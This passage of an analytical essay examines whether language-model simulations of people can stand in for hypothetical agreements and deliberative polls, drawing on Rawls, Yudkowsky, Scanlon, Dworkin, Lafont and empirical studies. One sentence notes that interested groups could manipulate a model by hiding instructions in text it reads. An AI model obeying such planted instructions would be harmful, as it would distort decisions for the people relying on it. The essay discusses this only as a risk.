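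The direction of GPT-5.1's error also depended on the question. After the briefing, its simulated voters became more critical of the other party and much less critical of their own, so a correction based on one kind of question could fail on the other. The comparison with real participants is somewhat unfair, because they also talked to each other and questioned experts. The models are between one and two years old.

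Two other studies bear on whether corrections transfer. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers trained models on ten topics to predict how people would rate summaries of a deliberation. The models were much less accurate on two new topics, even though rating a summary is much simpler than changing one's mind. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) reports that simulated groups often respond to an experiment in the same direction as human groups. Adding the simulated results to a small human sample sometimes improved estimates, but on average the human sample alone was more accurate.

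The data for a proper test already exist. *DeliberationBench* collects opinions before and after deliberation on 65 proposals from four American polls. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses opinion data from three events and, for one of them, links changes of opinion to transcripts of the small-group discussions. A fair test would hold back whole topics, because seeing the results for six proposals about chatbots would help a model predict the result for a seventh. *DeliberationBench* covers only 12 topics, which is few for such a test. The simulation would have to predict opinions after deliberation more accurately than a guess that nobody changes their mind, and at least some of the polls should be too recent for the model to have seen their results.

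In *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 real Americans discussed either the proposals or an unrelated topic with a chatbot. Conversations about the proposals took ten minutes on average and tended to shift opinion in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but it did not narrow after the chatbot conversations. Information may therefore account for some of deliberation's effect, but opponents may need to meet for their views to move closer.

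### Informed opinion without a language model

Political scientists were estimating what a better-informed public would think long before chatbots existed. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes a 1996 study of how Americans would have voted in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had been "fully informed". Althaus applied the approach to opinions on policies, including abortion rights, in the 2003 book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*.

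The method starts with a survey that records people's opinions, characteristics and political knowledge. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* gives the number of senators per state as an example of a knowledge question. Researchers then estimate how opinion varies with knowledge among people of similar age, income, education and other characteristics. Finally, they assign each respondent the opinion that the best-informed people with similar characteristics tend to hold, and add up the results.

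Suppose a population is half renters and half homeowners, with these levels of support for a housing policy:

| | Share who are well informed | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 20% | 70% | 50% |
| Homeowners | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Current support is 54% among renters and 44% among homeowners, or 49% overall. If everyone held the views of well-informed people in their own group, support would be 70% among renters and 40% among homeowners, or 55% overall. Polling only the well informed would give 47.5%, because most of them are homeowners. The method changes only how informed people are, so the population's mix of interests stays the same.

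It assumes that a poorly informed renter who learned more would think like today's well-informed renters. The main objection is that people who follow politics may differ from their neighbours in ways the survey doesn't record. For example, they may have grown up in political families or have stronger convictions, and those differences might explain their opinions better than their knowledge does.

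Sekhon argues in *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies* that such a comparison can't show the effect of knowledge. He instead matched American voters who were similar to begin with and compared those whose level of information changed during a campaign with those whose level did not. In September the two groups differed in how they intended to vote, but by election day the difference had gone. In Mexico, differences linked to information persisted. These results are about voting. Parties and campaigns may help voters more in choosing a candidate than in forming an opinion on housing.

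Sekhon also objects more broadly that if everyone were well informed, candidates, parties and the news media would behave differently, so voters would face different choices. He knows of no way to estimate that result from data.

The older method nevertheless has evidence in its favour that simulated deliberation still lacks. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared the method's estimates with the results of a deliberative poll of the same respondents and found them broadly similar. On most issues, the public's overall opinion changed only modestly because individual changes cancelled out, but on a significant minority of issues it shifted substantially. Anyone who proposes to predict deliberative polls with a language model should have to show that it does better than this much simpler calculation, whose assumption is at least easy to state and dispute.

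### No answers to correct with

The correction formula needs answers from real people, and for idealized agreement there are none. Nobody has answered a survey from behind a veil of ignorance, or after becoming the person they wish to be. Leaving the correction out amounts to assuming that the simulation has no error. Correcting with answers from a deliberative poll would move the estimate towards what people think after a weekend of discussion, which may be quite different from what the idealized people would decide.

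Bartels and Althaus's method doesn't fill the gap either. It can assign people the opinions of the best-informed respondents in a survey, but those respondents may be mistaken or prejudiced, and they know their own social position.

A developer can't confirm a simulated result by checking that several models agree, because the models may share the same errors. In tests by Bang and colleagues, when the best model missed the real figure by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time. The researchers could detect those shared errors only because they had real survey results to compare with.

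## Which flaws matter for which hypothetical procedure?

Each hypothetical procedure needs something different from its participants, so we can work out which simulation errors would harm it, even though nobody can measure how far a simulation is from an agreement that no one has made. For example, simulated participants who all reason alike would be useless for a survey but might suit Rawls's original position quite well.

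### The original position needs only one chooser

Flattening does no harm in simulating Rawls's original position, because one careful chooser can stand in for all the parties. The parties have the same information and interests, so they have nothing to bargain over, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They compare conceptions of justice from a fixed list, two at a time, until one remains, rather than holding an open-ended debate. Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* treats this as a problem of rational choice and adds that anyone can enter the original position by arguing within its restrictions.

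The choice depends on the rule the chooser follows. Suppose policy A gives 90% of people a well-being of 10 and the other 10% a well-being of 2, while policy B gives everyone 7. The economist John Harsanyi held that someone who doesn't know their position should assume an equal chance of being anybody and choose the highest expected well-being. This is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 under A and 7 under B, so the chooser picks A. Rawls thought the chooser should pick the option whose worst outcome is best (the maximin rule). The worst outcome is 2 under A and 7 under B, so the chooser picks B.

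In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. For example, it ranks a gamble that pays either 0.01 or 1 above one that pays either 0 or 100. Rawls accepted that maximin is usually a bad rule but thought the original position was an exception, because the parties choose once, can never renegotiate, and without maximin might end up in a position they could not live with. This argument for B is strong if a well-being of 2 means persecution for one's religion, but much weaker if it means a smaller flat.

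The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a compromise that gives the worst-off extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Here B wins once the worst-off tenth receives more than 37.5% of the weight. Harsanyi gives them 10% and maximin gives them all of it. Weithman objects in *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Buchak's parties would need information that the ideals behind Rawls's version rule out. The dispute is still open, and counting simulated votes won't settle it. If a model habitually picks the option with the higher average, a thousand personas will all choose A, and the last 999 answers will add no evidence. The model could help only through its argument, which readers can check as they would anyone else's.

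Harsanyi's own version requires more knowledge about people. His chooser knows everyone's desires and doesn't know only which person they will be, so they have to judge how good each life is for whoever lives it. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that Rawls applied maximin only to what he called primary goods. These include rights, opportunities and income, which are easier to compare than happiness.

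Language models may be fairly good at comparing lives. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, gave pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. However, flattening is an advantage in this test. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree 58% of the time. Harsanyi's chooser also needs to know how much better one life is than another, which a single choice doesn't reveal.

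### Language models behind a veil of ignorance

*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer with language models in place of students. In the original, groups of five students had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. A random draw then put each student in one of five income classes and determined how much real money they received. The models played college students, spoke in turn, and had a bank balance in the prompt instead of real money.

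The table shows how many groups agreed on each principle. The main experiment used Google's Gemini models. Each of the last two columns combines groups run on three other models.

| Principle | Students | Gemini | Chinese models | Other American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible minimum income | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
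| Highest average with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The Gemini groups favoured the same principle as the students and agreed on it more often. This is a good match with the students, but it is weak evidence about what Rawls's parties would choose, because the students still knew their own tastes, families and politics. We also can't use that principle to choose between policies A and B until someone sets the minimum. A minimum of 1 allows A, which then wins because its average is higher, while a minimum of 3 rules A out.

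The differences between models are more troubling. The Chinese models chose the highest possible minimum, the principle closest to Rawls's, in 14 of 33 groups, compared with 4 of 33 for the other American models. Results also varied with language, though translation shouldn't change what rational parties with identical information decide. Among groups of Gemini agents, 4 of 34 failed to agree in English, compared with 15 of 34 in Spanish.

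In the 2025 workshop poster *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues had four small open models choose between societies with a high-income and a low-income group. The researchers told the models they would be placed in one of the groups at random.

| High and low income | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 and $10,000 | $55,000 | $10,000 |
| $60,000 and $30,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |
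| $50,000 and $35,000 | $42,500 | $35,000 |
| $40,000 and $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

All the models avoided the most unequal society. Microsoft's phi4 always chose complete equality, while gemma3 and qwen3 mostly chose the two societies in between. Those middle choices are compatible with Harsanyi's rule alone, because extra money usually matters less to people who already have plenty, so the choices need not be a compromise between Harsanyi and Rawls. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the society with $60,000 and $30,000 has the highest expected well-being. Someone who cares even more about avoiding low incomes could choose complete equality without following maximin.

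To identify the rule, a researcher would have to vary the odds, as Neuman proposes. In the example of policies A and B, a chooser who assumes equal chances switches to B when the badly-off group exceeds 37.5% of the population, whereas one who follows maximin prefers B however small that group is.

A model may also follow no rule. In a later test, Dong and colleagues added social mobility, the chance of moving from the low-income group to the high-income one. In all 100 runs, phi4 chose the equal society with high mobility. Mobility is worthless in that society because both groups earn $40,000, so the model may have been responding to an attractive phrase. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that models' economic preferences changed with how the options were presented.

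Researchers have already tried Neuman's comparison, with and without the veil, on people. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) describes a harvesting game in which participants had fields of unequal quality and chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off or maximize the total harvest. Only some knew which field they had. According to Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI*, those who didn't know were more likely to favour the worst-off, and models can be compared with this human result.

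Simulated parties also can't complete the second half of Rawls's method, in which he compares the principles the parties choose with people's firmest convictions, such as that religious intolerance is unjust. Where the two conflict, he revises either the convictions or the description of the original position until they fit. The convictions have to come from real people, because a developer who let the model supply them too would be checking the model against itself.

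### Under extrapolated volition, lost variety looks like agreement

If an AI is supposed to act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree, one chooser can't represent everyone. A simulation that understates how much people differ will show agreement that doesn't exist.

Suppose a panel of twelve people considers a plan, and each independently has a 10% chance of still objecting after extrapolation. The chance that all twelve approve is 0.9^12, or 28%. If flattening reduces each person's chance of objecting to 1%, the chance of unanimous approval rises to 89%. Average support has risen only from 90% to 99%, and a nine-point error is not unusual for a silicon sample. A larger panel helps only if the simulation retains some dissent. If it makes every pensioner approve of the plan, simulating ten thousand pensioners will not reveal any objections among them.

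Yudkowsky gives weight to minorities with strong preferences, though he doesn't require unanimity. In his example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, confused one held by 60%. He gives no formula, but suppose a strong preference counts seven times as much as a weak one. The minority then has a weight of 70 against 60, and the AI leaves the matter alone. If a simulation shrinks the minority to 1%, its weight falls to 7 and the AI goes ahead. Arbital gives the example of animal-rights activists, whose strong opposition to harming animals should be decisive if most other people gain little from the harm.

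Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. The AI should be conservative about saying yes and "listen carefully for 'no'". Flattening mostly removes the people who would say no, so its errors favor acting. He also wanted the AI to stop when people's wishes are too unpredictable. Flattening defeats this safeguard because a flattened simulation gives nearly the same answer every time, which makes those wishes look certain.

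Caricature is less dangerous here. If a simulation exaggerates the disagreement between groups, the AI will not act on some matters where people would have agreed. That could be a great loss, for example if the matter were a cure for a disease, but it is the kind of failure Yudkowsky preferred.

A defender could reply that extrapolated people should disagree less than real ones, because many disagreements rest on mistakes. Arbital describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. So a fall in dissent is a flaw only when the dissenters disappear without their objections having been answered.

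### Scanlon's contractualism may depend on one missing person

T. M. Scanlon proposed another kind of hypothetical agreement in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can reject a principle because of what it would do to them, and the number of people on the other side doesn't outweigh one person's serious complaint. In Scanlon's best-known example, a worker named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast, but Scanlon thinks we should do it however many people are watching.

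In a very rough application to the earlier example, each person in the poorest tenth loses 5 if society chooses A over B, and each other person loses 3 if it chooses B over A. The strongest complaint is against A, so B is the better choice.

Now suppose that B depends on payments into bank accounts, and one person in a thousand can't open one. That person has a well-being of 1 under B and 10 under A. The strongest complaint is now against B, for a loss of 9. B's average has fallen by only 0.006, so a simulation that left this person out could estimate the average almost perfectly and still lead to the wrong policy. The same omission would reverse a maximin comparison of the two policies. Rawls's parties can choose a principle without knowing who exists, but applying it requires knowing who is worst off.

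Even a perfectly simulated random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up one in a thousand of the population. Real simulations also leave some people without a close counterpart, as the respondent coverage gap shows.

On the other hand, some common errors don't matter for Scanlon's theory. Objections don't need to appear in the right proportions, because a burden can justify rejecting a principle whether one person bears it or a million do. A researcher can also include unlikely people on purpose, and invented objections do limited harm if somebody checks them. Models that list many arguments are therefore better suited to this task than to a survey. But the simulated comments on American regulations contained far fewer outright objections and personal experiences than the real ones, and those contributions matter most for this theory.

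The model must identify who would object and judge how heavy the burden on them is. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins judged targeted advertising less intrusive than real people did. If a model underestimates a burden, a simulated person can raise the right objection but give it up too easily.

Neuman distinguishes three levels of imitation: using a group's vocabulary, matching its average opinions, and reproducing its trade-offs and internal disagreements. Only the last would make a persona a serious simulation of someone's moral reasoning. Neuman suggests testing for it with people whose circumstances suggest conflicting views, such as a poor conservative or a religious progressive, since a model can't derive their views from a single stereotype. Such people are also good candidates to have an objection nobody else has thought of.

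### Ideal deliberation needs reasons to do the work

In Cohen's ideal deliberation, reasons are supposed to settle the matter, so a simulated version needs participants who would have reached different conclusions if the reasons had been different. In the Korean experiment, about as many deliberators changed sides in a monologue sealed off from other participants as in a discussion. A simulation with this flaw lacks the responsiveness to reasons that ideal deliberation depends on, but the flaw doesn't matter for Rawls's parties, who have nothing to discuss.

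Predicting an outcome doesn't require re-enacting the process that produces it, as eclipse predictions show. A model could perhaps predict what free and equal citizens would conclude even if its simulated citizens never persuaded each other. For ordinary deliberative polls, a long record of correct predictions would justify trusting the model, however it reached them. Nobody can build such a record for ideal deliberation, so the transcript is the only evidence for the conclusion, and it is poor evidence if the reasons in it didn't produce the result.

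Premature agreement is another problem. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, the AI agents' individual rankings moved more strongly towards the group's choice than the students' did. In Cohen's procedure, participants vote when they can't agree, so a false consensus would prevent a vote that should have happened. Flattening makes false consensus more likely and removes some of the experiences that people draw their reasons from. Caricature leaves participants arguing with stereotypes.

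A simple test would be to replace one participant's good argument with a bad one of the same length and tone. If the others change their minds just as often, the quality of the argument isn't having any effect.

### Perhaps a simulation should differ from the public

A good reply to much of the evidence against simulated people is that surveys record what people think now, including the mistakes and prejudices that idealization is supposed to remove. A simulation that matched Fred's survey answer would say that he wants box A, although the diamond he is after is in box B. Rawls introduced the veil to exclude the knowledge that "allows them to be guided by their prejudices." When Peng and colleagues complain that digital twins are too rational and too well informed, an advocate of extrapolated volition might say that this is how they ought to be.

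A mismatch with present opinion doesn't establish whether a simulation of idealized people is right or wrong. The model's answer could differ from the public's because the model has removed a bias or because it has substituted an opinion of its own, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

### Delegates and trustees

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) comes closest to testing this. It uses the political distinction between a delegate, who votes as the constituents would, and a trustee, who does what seems best for them. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, telling the electors of Bristol that a representative "owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment".

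GPT-4o wrote life stories for 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then cast each person's votes on policy issues that divide experts, such as immigration and universal healthcare, and on issues with a fairly stable expert consensus, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. As a delegate, each model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes and a no would each serve the person, on a scale from 0 to 100, and voted for whichever scored higher.

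One version of the trustee's calculation combines two scores:

total = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

Suppose a yes scores 30 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while a no scores 60 and 50. If α, the weight on the short term, is 0.8, yes gets 40 and no gets 58. If α is 0.2, yes gets 70 and no gets 52, so the vote changes from no to yes. Another version scored six successive five-year periods and gave later ones less weight.

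The researchers also asked each model for its own position, without a voter. The table shows how often the votes on contested policies agreed with that position when the trustee gave most weight to the long term.

| | As delegate | As trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, all voters | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku, all voters | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, all voters | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini, all voters | 62% | 73% |
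| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

When models judged what was good for people, the votes moved towards what the models already favoured. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans and people on low incomes moved furthest. But votes cast on behalf of Democrats shifted slightly the other way, as did Claude Haiku's votes on considering race and gender in hiring.

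Where experts agreed, the trustees usually moved towards the experts. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. This would be a success for idealization if the trustees were correcting mistakes, but they may have been following the model's own opinion. Every model also took the expert position on these policies, so Fulay and colleagues had no case in which the two would have led to different votes.

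The study's voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served them well. Its models are now old, but more capable ones may not solve the problem, because the larger models in the study showed bigger gaps between the two roles. A trustee also differs from extrapolated volition, because a model that scores people's long-term welfare can easily neglect what they value for other reasons. For example, a Republican who opposes immigration on principle might accept all the economic forecasts and still vote no.

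### How to tell a removed bias from the model's opinion

When a bias is removed, someone should be able to say what removed it. Fred changes boxes because he learns where the diamond is, and he wouldn't change if the diamond were in box A. Researchers can test whether a fact caused a simulated change by reversing the fact or replacing it with something irrelevant. Much of the change in Wali and Tayyab's simulated voters failed this test, because articles on pasta and chess also produced it.

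Researchers can also change the model's leaning while keeping the people and facts the same. Suppose one model leans towards a policy, another leans against it, and both correctly predict that 50% of the public supports it today. If they estimate idealized support at 75% and 25% respectively, each has probably moved towards its own leaning. If both estimate 65%, that is better evidence about idealized support, although models trained on similar text could share a bias. Taubenfeld and colleagues made a similar comparison by fine-tuning a model used to simulate debates, and the debaters drifted towards the model's new leaning.

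The most useful cases would be those where known facts contradict the model's usual answers, because a model that can correct people only toward those answers isn't extrapolating their wishes. The method is limited because such cases are harder to find for values than for facts, since no experiment can establish, for example, the correct idealized view of abortion.

Someone can check a modest extrapolation by explaining the result to the real person and seeing whether they agree. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. He thinks a human helping a friend should stop where the friend would still disagree after hearing the argument. However, a persuasive AI could get the person to agree to a bad conclusion. The check also fails for long-distance extrapolations,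 where the model has the most freedom to substitute its own view.

The original position faces a version of the same problem. A prompt can leave out a persona, but it can't remove the leanings a model acquired in training. Those leanings can still affect the model's answers behind the veil of ignorance, just as a rich man's assumptions can affect his.

The table sets the main flaws against the four procedures.

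| Flaw | Original position | Extrapolated volition | Scanlon's contractualism | Ideal deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | Harmless when choosing principles | Serious: hides dissent and looks like agreement | Serious if it removes the person with the strongest objection | Serious: removes reasons that come from different experiences |
| Caricature | Mostly harmless, as the parties don't know their group | Invents conflict, so the AI does too little | Misstates what people object to | Makes participants answer stereotypes |
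| Wrong overall percentages | Harmless | Serious: can turn disagreement into agreement | Mostly harmless | Matters if the group has to vote |
| Results that change with the prompt or model | Serious: there may be no stable rule of choice | Serious: the same person seems to want different things | Less serious if several versions reveal more objections | Serious: arbitrary details can decide the outcome |
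| The model's own leaning | Serious: can determine the rule of choice | Serious: passes for people's improved wishes | Serious: can make a burden seem lighter than it is | Serious: can decide the debate before it begins |
| Participants who don't respond to each other | Harmless | Serious where people would have influenced each other | Mostly harmless, as objections can be compared directly | Fatal |

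## What may simulated participants be used for, and who must still be asked?

Suppose a simulation with none of these flaws had correctly predicted, before the 2023 deliberative poll on chatbots, that 51.8% of the American participants would end up opposing the secret use of past conversations. Meta could have skipped the event and saved its cost. But it could not have told its users that a cross-section of Americans had considered the practice and opposed it, because the deliberation would not have taken place.

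Meta loses nothing by using simulated participants if it only wants to know what informed people would think. But it loses a good deal if it wants the result to justify a policy to the people who have to live with it, because those people never agreed to the policy, had no chance to object, and missed whatever they might have gained from taking part.

### A predicted yes is not a yes

Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973) uses a poker game to explain why a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Two players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other is about to win and refuses. The first player can argue that the second would have agreed to this if somebody had raised it before the game. That is probably true, but the argument persuades only because throwing in the hand is obviously fair, so the imagined agreement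 adds nothing to it.

Sometimes a hypothetical agreement doesn't even point to a good argument. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. Dworkin says a court could not fairly force a sale at $100 on Wednesday because the owner would have accepted on Monday. Even a perfect simulation showing that the owner would have accepted would not make the forced sale fair.

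The example is an objection to the original position. Extrapolated volition reverses the problem, because the informed owner would refuse $100 while the real one, who knows nothing about art, wants to sell. An AI that blocked the sale might benefit the owner, but it would be doing so without being asked.

Dworkin allows that a predicted yes sometimes counts. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding can justify a transfusion on the grounds that he would have consented, even if he later converts to a religion that forbids it. His will already inclined that way, so he lost nothing by not being asked. A good digital twin could help this doctor. But *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a clinic that tests treatments on a model of a patient, Diego, before treating him. If Diego can speak, the clinic should ask him. The paper also warns that institutions may prefer simulated people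 because real ones are slower, more expensive and more likely to resist, although a fair procedure is supposed to let people express resistance.

### Deferring to a discussion nobody had

Some political theorists object even to letting real mini-publics make binding decisions. Supporters say that a mini-public both mirrors the population and filters its opinions through information and discussion. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, replies that this filtering stops the mini-public from mirroring the population. The event is meant to inform its members and change how they think, so by the end they know far more than other citizens and often hold different views.

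A citizen who didn't take part in a mini-public can study the arguments and reach her own conclusion, but then she is trusting her own judgment, not the mini-public's. Otherwise she has to accept the majority's conclusion because people like her reached it. Lafont points out that the minority read the same papers, heard the same experts and disagreed, so the citizen can't assume that she would have joined the majority, and accepting its decision anyway is blind deference. A simulated mini-public would require even more deference, because she would also have to trust that the model represented people like her.

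Lafont thinks such shortcuts also have a practical drawback. The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested giving control of criminal sentencing to a commission that includes a sample of the public, so that politicians could not exploit anger about a horrific crime. Lafont answers that the rest of the public would remain just as easy to manipulate. In her view, Europe is safe from a return of the death penalty because most Europeans have made up their own minds against it. A simulated mini-public would not inform even the few hundred people who would take part in a real one.

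A whole country can't deliberate about everything, and officials and courts already make most decisions. But voters can remove many officials, and people can appeal many court rulings. Lafont herself doesn't rule out every binding mini-public.

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) consider language models that vote on people's behalf, setting aside whether the models would be accurate. They admit that such representatives might follow people's views more faithfully than politicians do, but they oppose the idea because democratic procedures do more than collect preferences.

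These procedures give the losers a reason to accept defeat. A majority vote is easy to follow, but nobody can inspect how a language model turned thousands of opinions into a compromise. Groups with a lot at stake would also have an incentive to tamper with the model, for example by hiding instructions in the text it reads. Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models are the wrong tool for reconciling competing interests, which requires procedures that are fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. They add that people sometimes move closer to their opponents by meeting them, which a model can't do for them.

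*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) offers some evidence about what participants themselves want. Those who could neither express their views nor see how the votes added up described the process as hollow. For participants who could see the votes, seeing them did the most to make the decision seem legitimate. But one participant said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy", so a transparent procedure won't satisfy everyone.

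Better design could meet part of the objection. Under a simple majority rule, people would keep control of their votes if they could see and change what their digital twins had chosen before the count. But people who left everything to their twins would get no practice in politics. Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s, thought that juries were slower than judges and made more legal mistakes, yet valued them for teaching citizens to take responsibility. The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* argues that AI tools for collecting opinions more efficiently do nothing to develop citizens in this way.

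Practice at deliberating doesn't guarantee good decisions. Male citizens in ancient Athens had a great deal of it, and their assembly still executed its generals after the battle of Arginusae. People can also gain political experience without discussing every question, so this argument supports holding some real deliberations rather than banning simulated ones.

### Reasons, absent people and advice

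According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, Dworkin's objection is decisive only if the imagined agreement is supposed to bind people through consent. Rawls's defenders instead use the imagined agreement to reveal reasons.

This reply works only if real people share the imagined parties' reasons. Suppose perfectly rational and informed parties would have no religious beliefs, and so no interest in religious freedom. Their agreement would be of little use to a society whose members hold conflicting religious beliefs. Moreover, Rawls held that principles of justice are fully justified only when actual citizens endorse them for their own reasons. A simulated original position could give those citizens an argument to consider, but they would still have to decide for themselves whether to endorse the principles.

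Nobody can ask the residents of 2150 about burying nuclear waste near their town, but someone has to decide where to put it. A simulated resident might raise an objection that today's planners have missed. However, people who don't exist yet have no wishes to respect, unlike an unconscious patient, who had wishes before losing consciousness. Any simulation of future people's wishes is based on text written by earlier generations, and nobody alive now can check it. It would be safer to appoint a human guardian for them, who could use simulations but would have to defend any conclusion in public. Planners should still ask the town's present residents rather than simulate them, even if visiting them is expensive.

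An estimate can also guide a decision without authorizing it. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood compares the conclusions of idealized people to advice from a more thoughtful version of oneself. A simulation used as an adviser can meet a much lower standard, since people can learn from an adviser who has no authority over them. But they must be able to reject the advice. If a ministry had followed its simulation's recommendation 200 times in a row, it would be hard to tell whether anyone there was still making the decisions.

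### Is a poll a measurement or a forecast?

In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht raises this question about ordinary polls by distinguishing forecasts from measurements. A forecast predicts something that hasn't happened yet, such as a count of ballots, and forecasters needn't talk to voters. Many experts think they can predict elections from economic growth, presidential approval and whether the incumbent is running. A measurement must be of something that already exists, and Recht doubts that anyone has said clearly enough what "public opinion" is.

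Recht is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon samples but thinks language models are excellent at prediction. He mentions new work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which the models predicted the results of randomized trials published in 2026 surprisingly well. He says the academic disputes are about measurement and what the answers mean.

Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into the centre. It could use simulated residents to forecast how many drivers will switch to the train, then check the forecast against next year's ticket sales. But if it uses the simulation to announce that 58% of residents support the charge, people will assume that it asked residents. The figure might match what a poll would have found, but it is still a prediction, and real residents have had no chance to give a different answer.

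Sometimes people don't form a settled opinion until they have worked on a problem together. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute retells David Robinson's account of how Americans agreed on an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but then had to share it with patients and donor families, who had different ideas of fairness. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most of them could accept. The debate changed what they thought an acceptable algorithm would look like, so a survey at the start could not have measured the views they ended up with.

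A simulated deliberative poll can be treated as a forecast if someone may later hold the real event. An estimate of idealized agreement is better treated as an argument and judged on its merits, because no future event will confirm it as a forecast and it does not measure any existing opinion.

### Five uses, from easiest to hardest

The more a decision depends on a simulation, the more the simulation has to get right. The table proposes a standard for each use.

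| Use | What the simulation must get right | Evidence needed | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying out a questionnaire | Which questions are unclear or lack an answer option | It finds most of the faults that trial interviews with real people reveal | The survey's designer |
| Listing arguments for human deliberators | The range of arguments, in any proportion | Comparison with arguments people made on topics new to the model, with rare ones counted separately | The deliberators |
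| Flagging likely objections | Who would object, and why | The share of real objections it identified in advance, especially from small groups | Anyone the proposal affects |
| Advising a decision | How many people hold a view, or how far it would change | Predictions recorded before the real results on similar questions, and more accurate than simpler methods | A decision-maker who answers to the public, and affected people on appeal |
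| Replacing a decision | The outcome, including the interests of unusual people | The same record of predictions, plus people's actual consent to the method | The people who gave that consent, at any time |

Simulated respondents can be used to try out a questionnaire, because their mistakes do little harm when real people will still answer the final survey. A simulated respondent who lives alone might show that the question "How often do you and your partner eat meat?" needs another answer option. If the simulation reveals no faults, the designer should still try the questions on a few people, since changes in wording that sway human respondents often don't affect models' answers.

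When a model is used to list arguments, the deliberators should write down their own before they see its list, so that the list doesn't limit what they discuss. The comparisons with newspaper essays and public comments showed that models find common arguments much more reliably than rare ones or those based on personal experience. Lazar and Manuali doubt that democratic politics lacks proposals, and they may be right about national debates. A list is probably more useful to a town council facing a question that few people have written about.

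A simulated objection can be a reason to consult people, but consultation should never be skipped because a simulation raised no objection. Suppose an agency is drafting 500 rules, 20 of which would seriously harm some group, and a simulation flags 60 rules, including 15 of the harmful ones. If the agency holds extra meetings about those 60 and still invites comments on the rest, it has probably caught some problems early. If it stops inviting comments on the other 440, the groups harmed by the five rules that the simulation missed lose their chance to object.

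Lafont recommends a similar role for real mini-publics, which could identify obscure decisions, such as those on trade agreements or gene editing, that the public needs to know about. Simulations could search many more documents, but the people affected must be able to correct the results. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) proposes giving them the findings in plain language, an account of what the model can't capture and a formal chance to contest the interpretation before the findings influence policy. The people affected should also help choose the scenarios and what the simulation measures, since it may be too late to change the question once they see the results.

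*Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes that participants check AI-written summaries of their discussions before decision-makers see them. This works because the participants know what they said. Nobody can check an invented persona's comments in the same way, so the agency has to find real people in that persona's situation.

**Advising a decision.** Dworkin's poker game suggests that officials who use simulations should be able to justify the decision without mentioning the predicted agreement. Residents can dispute a justification such as "The charge will reduce traffic, and people who need to drive for medical reasons won't pay it," but they have nothing to argue with if officials say only that simulated residents approved the charge.

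Jang and colleagues argue, based on their results, against using simulated participants "to stand in for a public in policy decisions". Their evidence is about errors in the simulations, so a more accurate simulation could overcome their objection, at least where officials only want a forecast.

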